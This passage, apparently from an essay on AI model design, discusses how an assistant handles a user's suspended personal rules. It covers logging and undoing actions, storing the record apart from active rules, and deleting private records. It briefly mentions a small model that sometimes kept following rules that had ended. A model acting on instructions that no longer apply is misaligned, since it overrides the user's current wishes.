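Restoring the rule's text may not be enough. If the rule was inactive for three weeks, she may have agreed to four early meetings, and restoring it won't remove them. The assistant should list what it did, or stopped doing, because of the suspension. When she restores the rule, it can show her the four meetings and offer to move them. In 2025, OpenAI similarly told agents taking actions that are hard to reverse to document what they do and explain how to undo it. It also preferred changes the assistant could reverse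 itself to changes the user would have to reverse.

The software should store this record separately from the rules it gives the model, because the model might otherwise follow a rule that has ended, as Zhu's small model sometimes did. The assistant can open the record when the user asks what changed.

An old rule can also reveal something private, such as a quarrel with a brother or a course of treatment. A suspended rule should stay in the archive until the user decides what to do with it, but once she has ended a rule, the software could delete the record after, say, 90 days. If she asks it to forget the rule completely, it should delete the record too, after warning her that she can't restore it.
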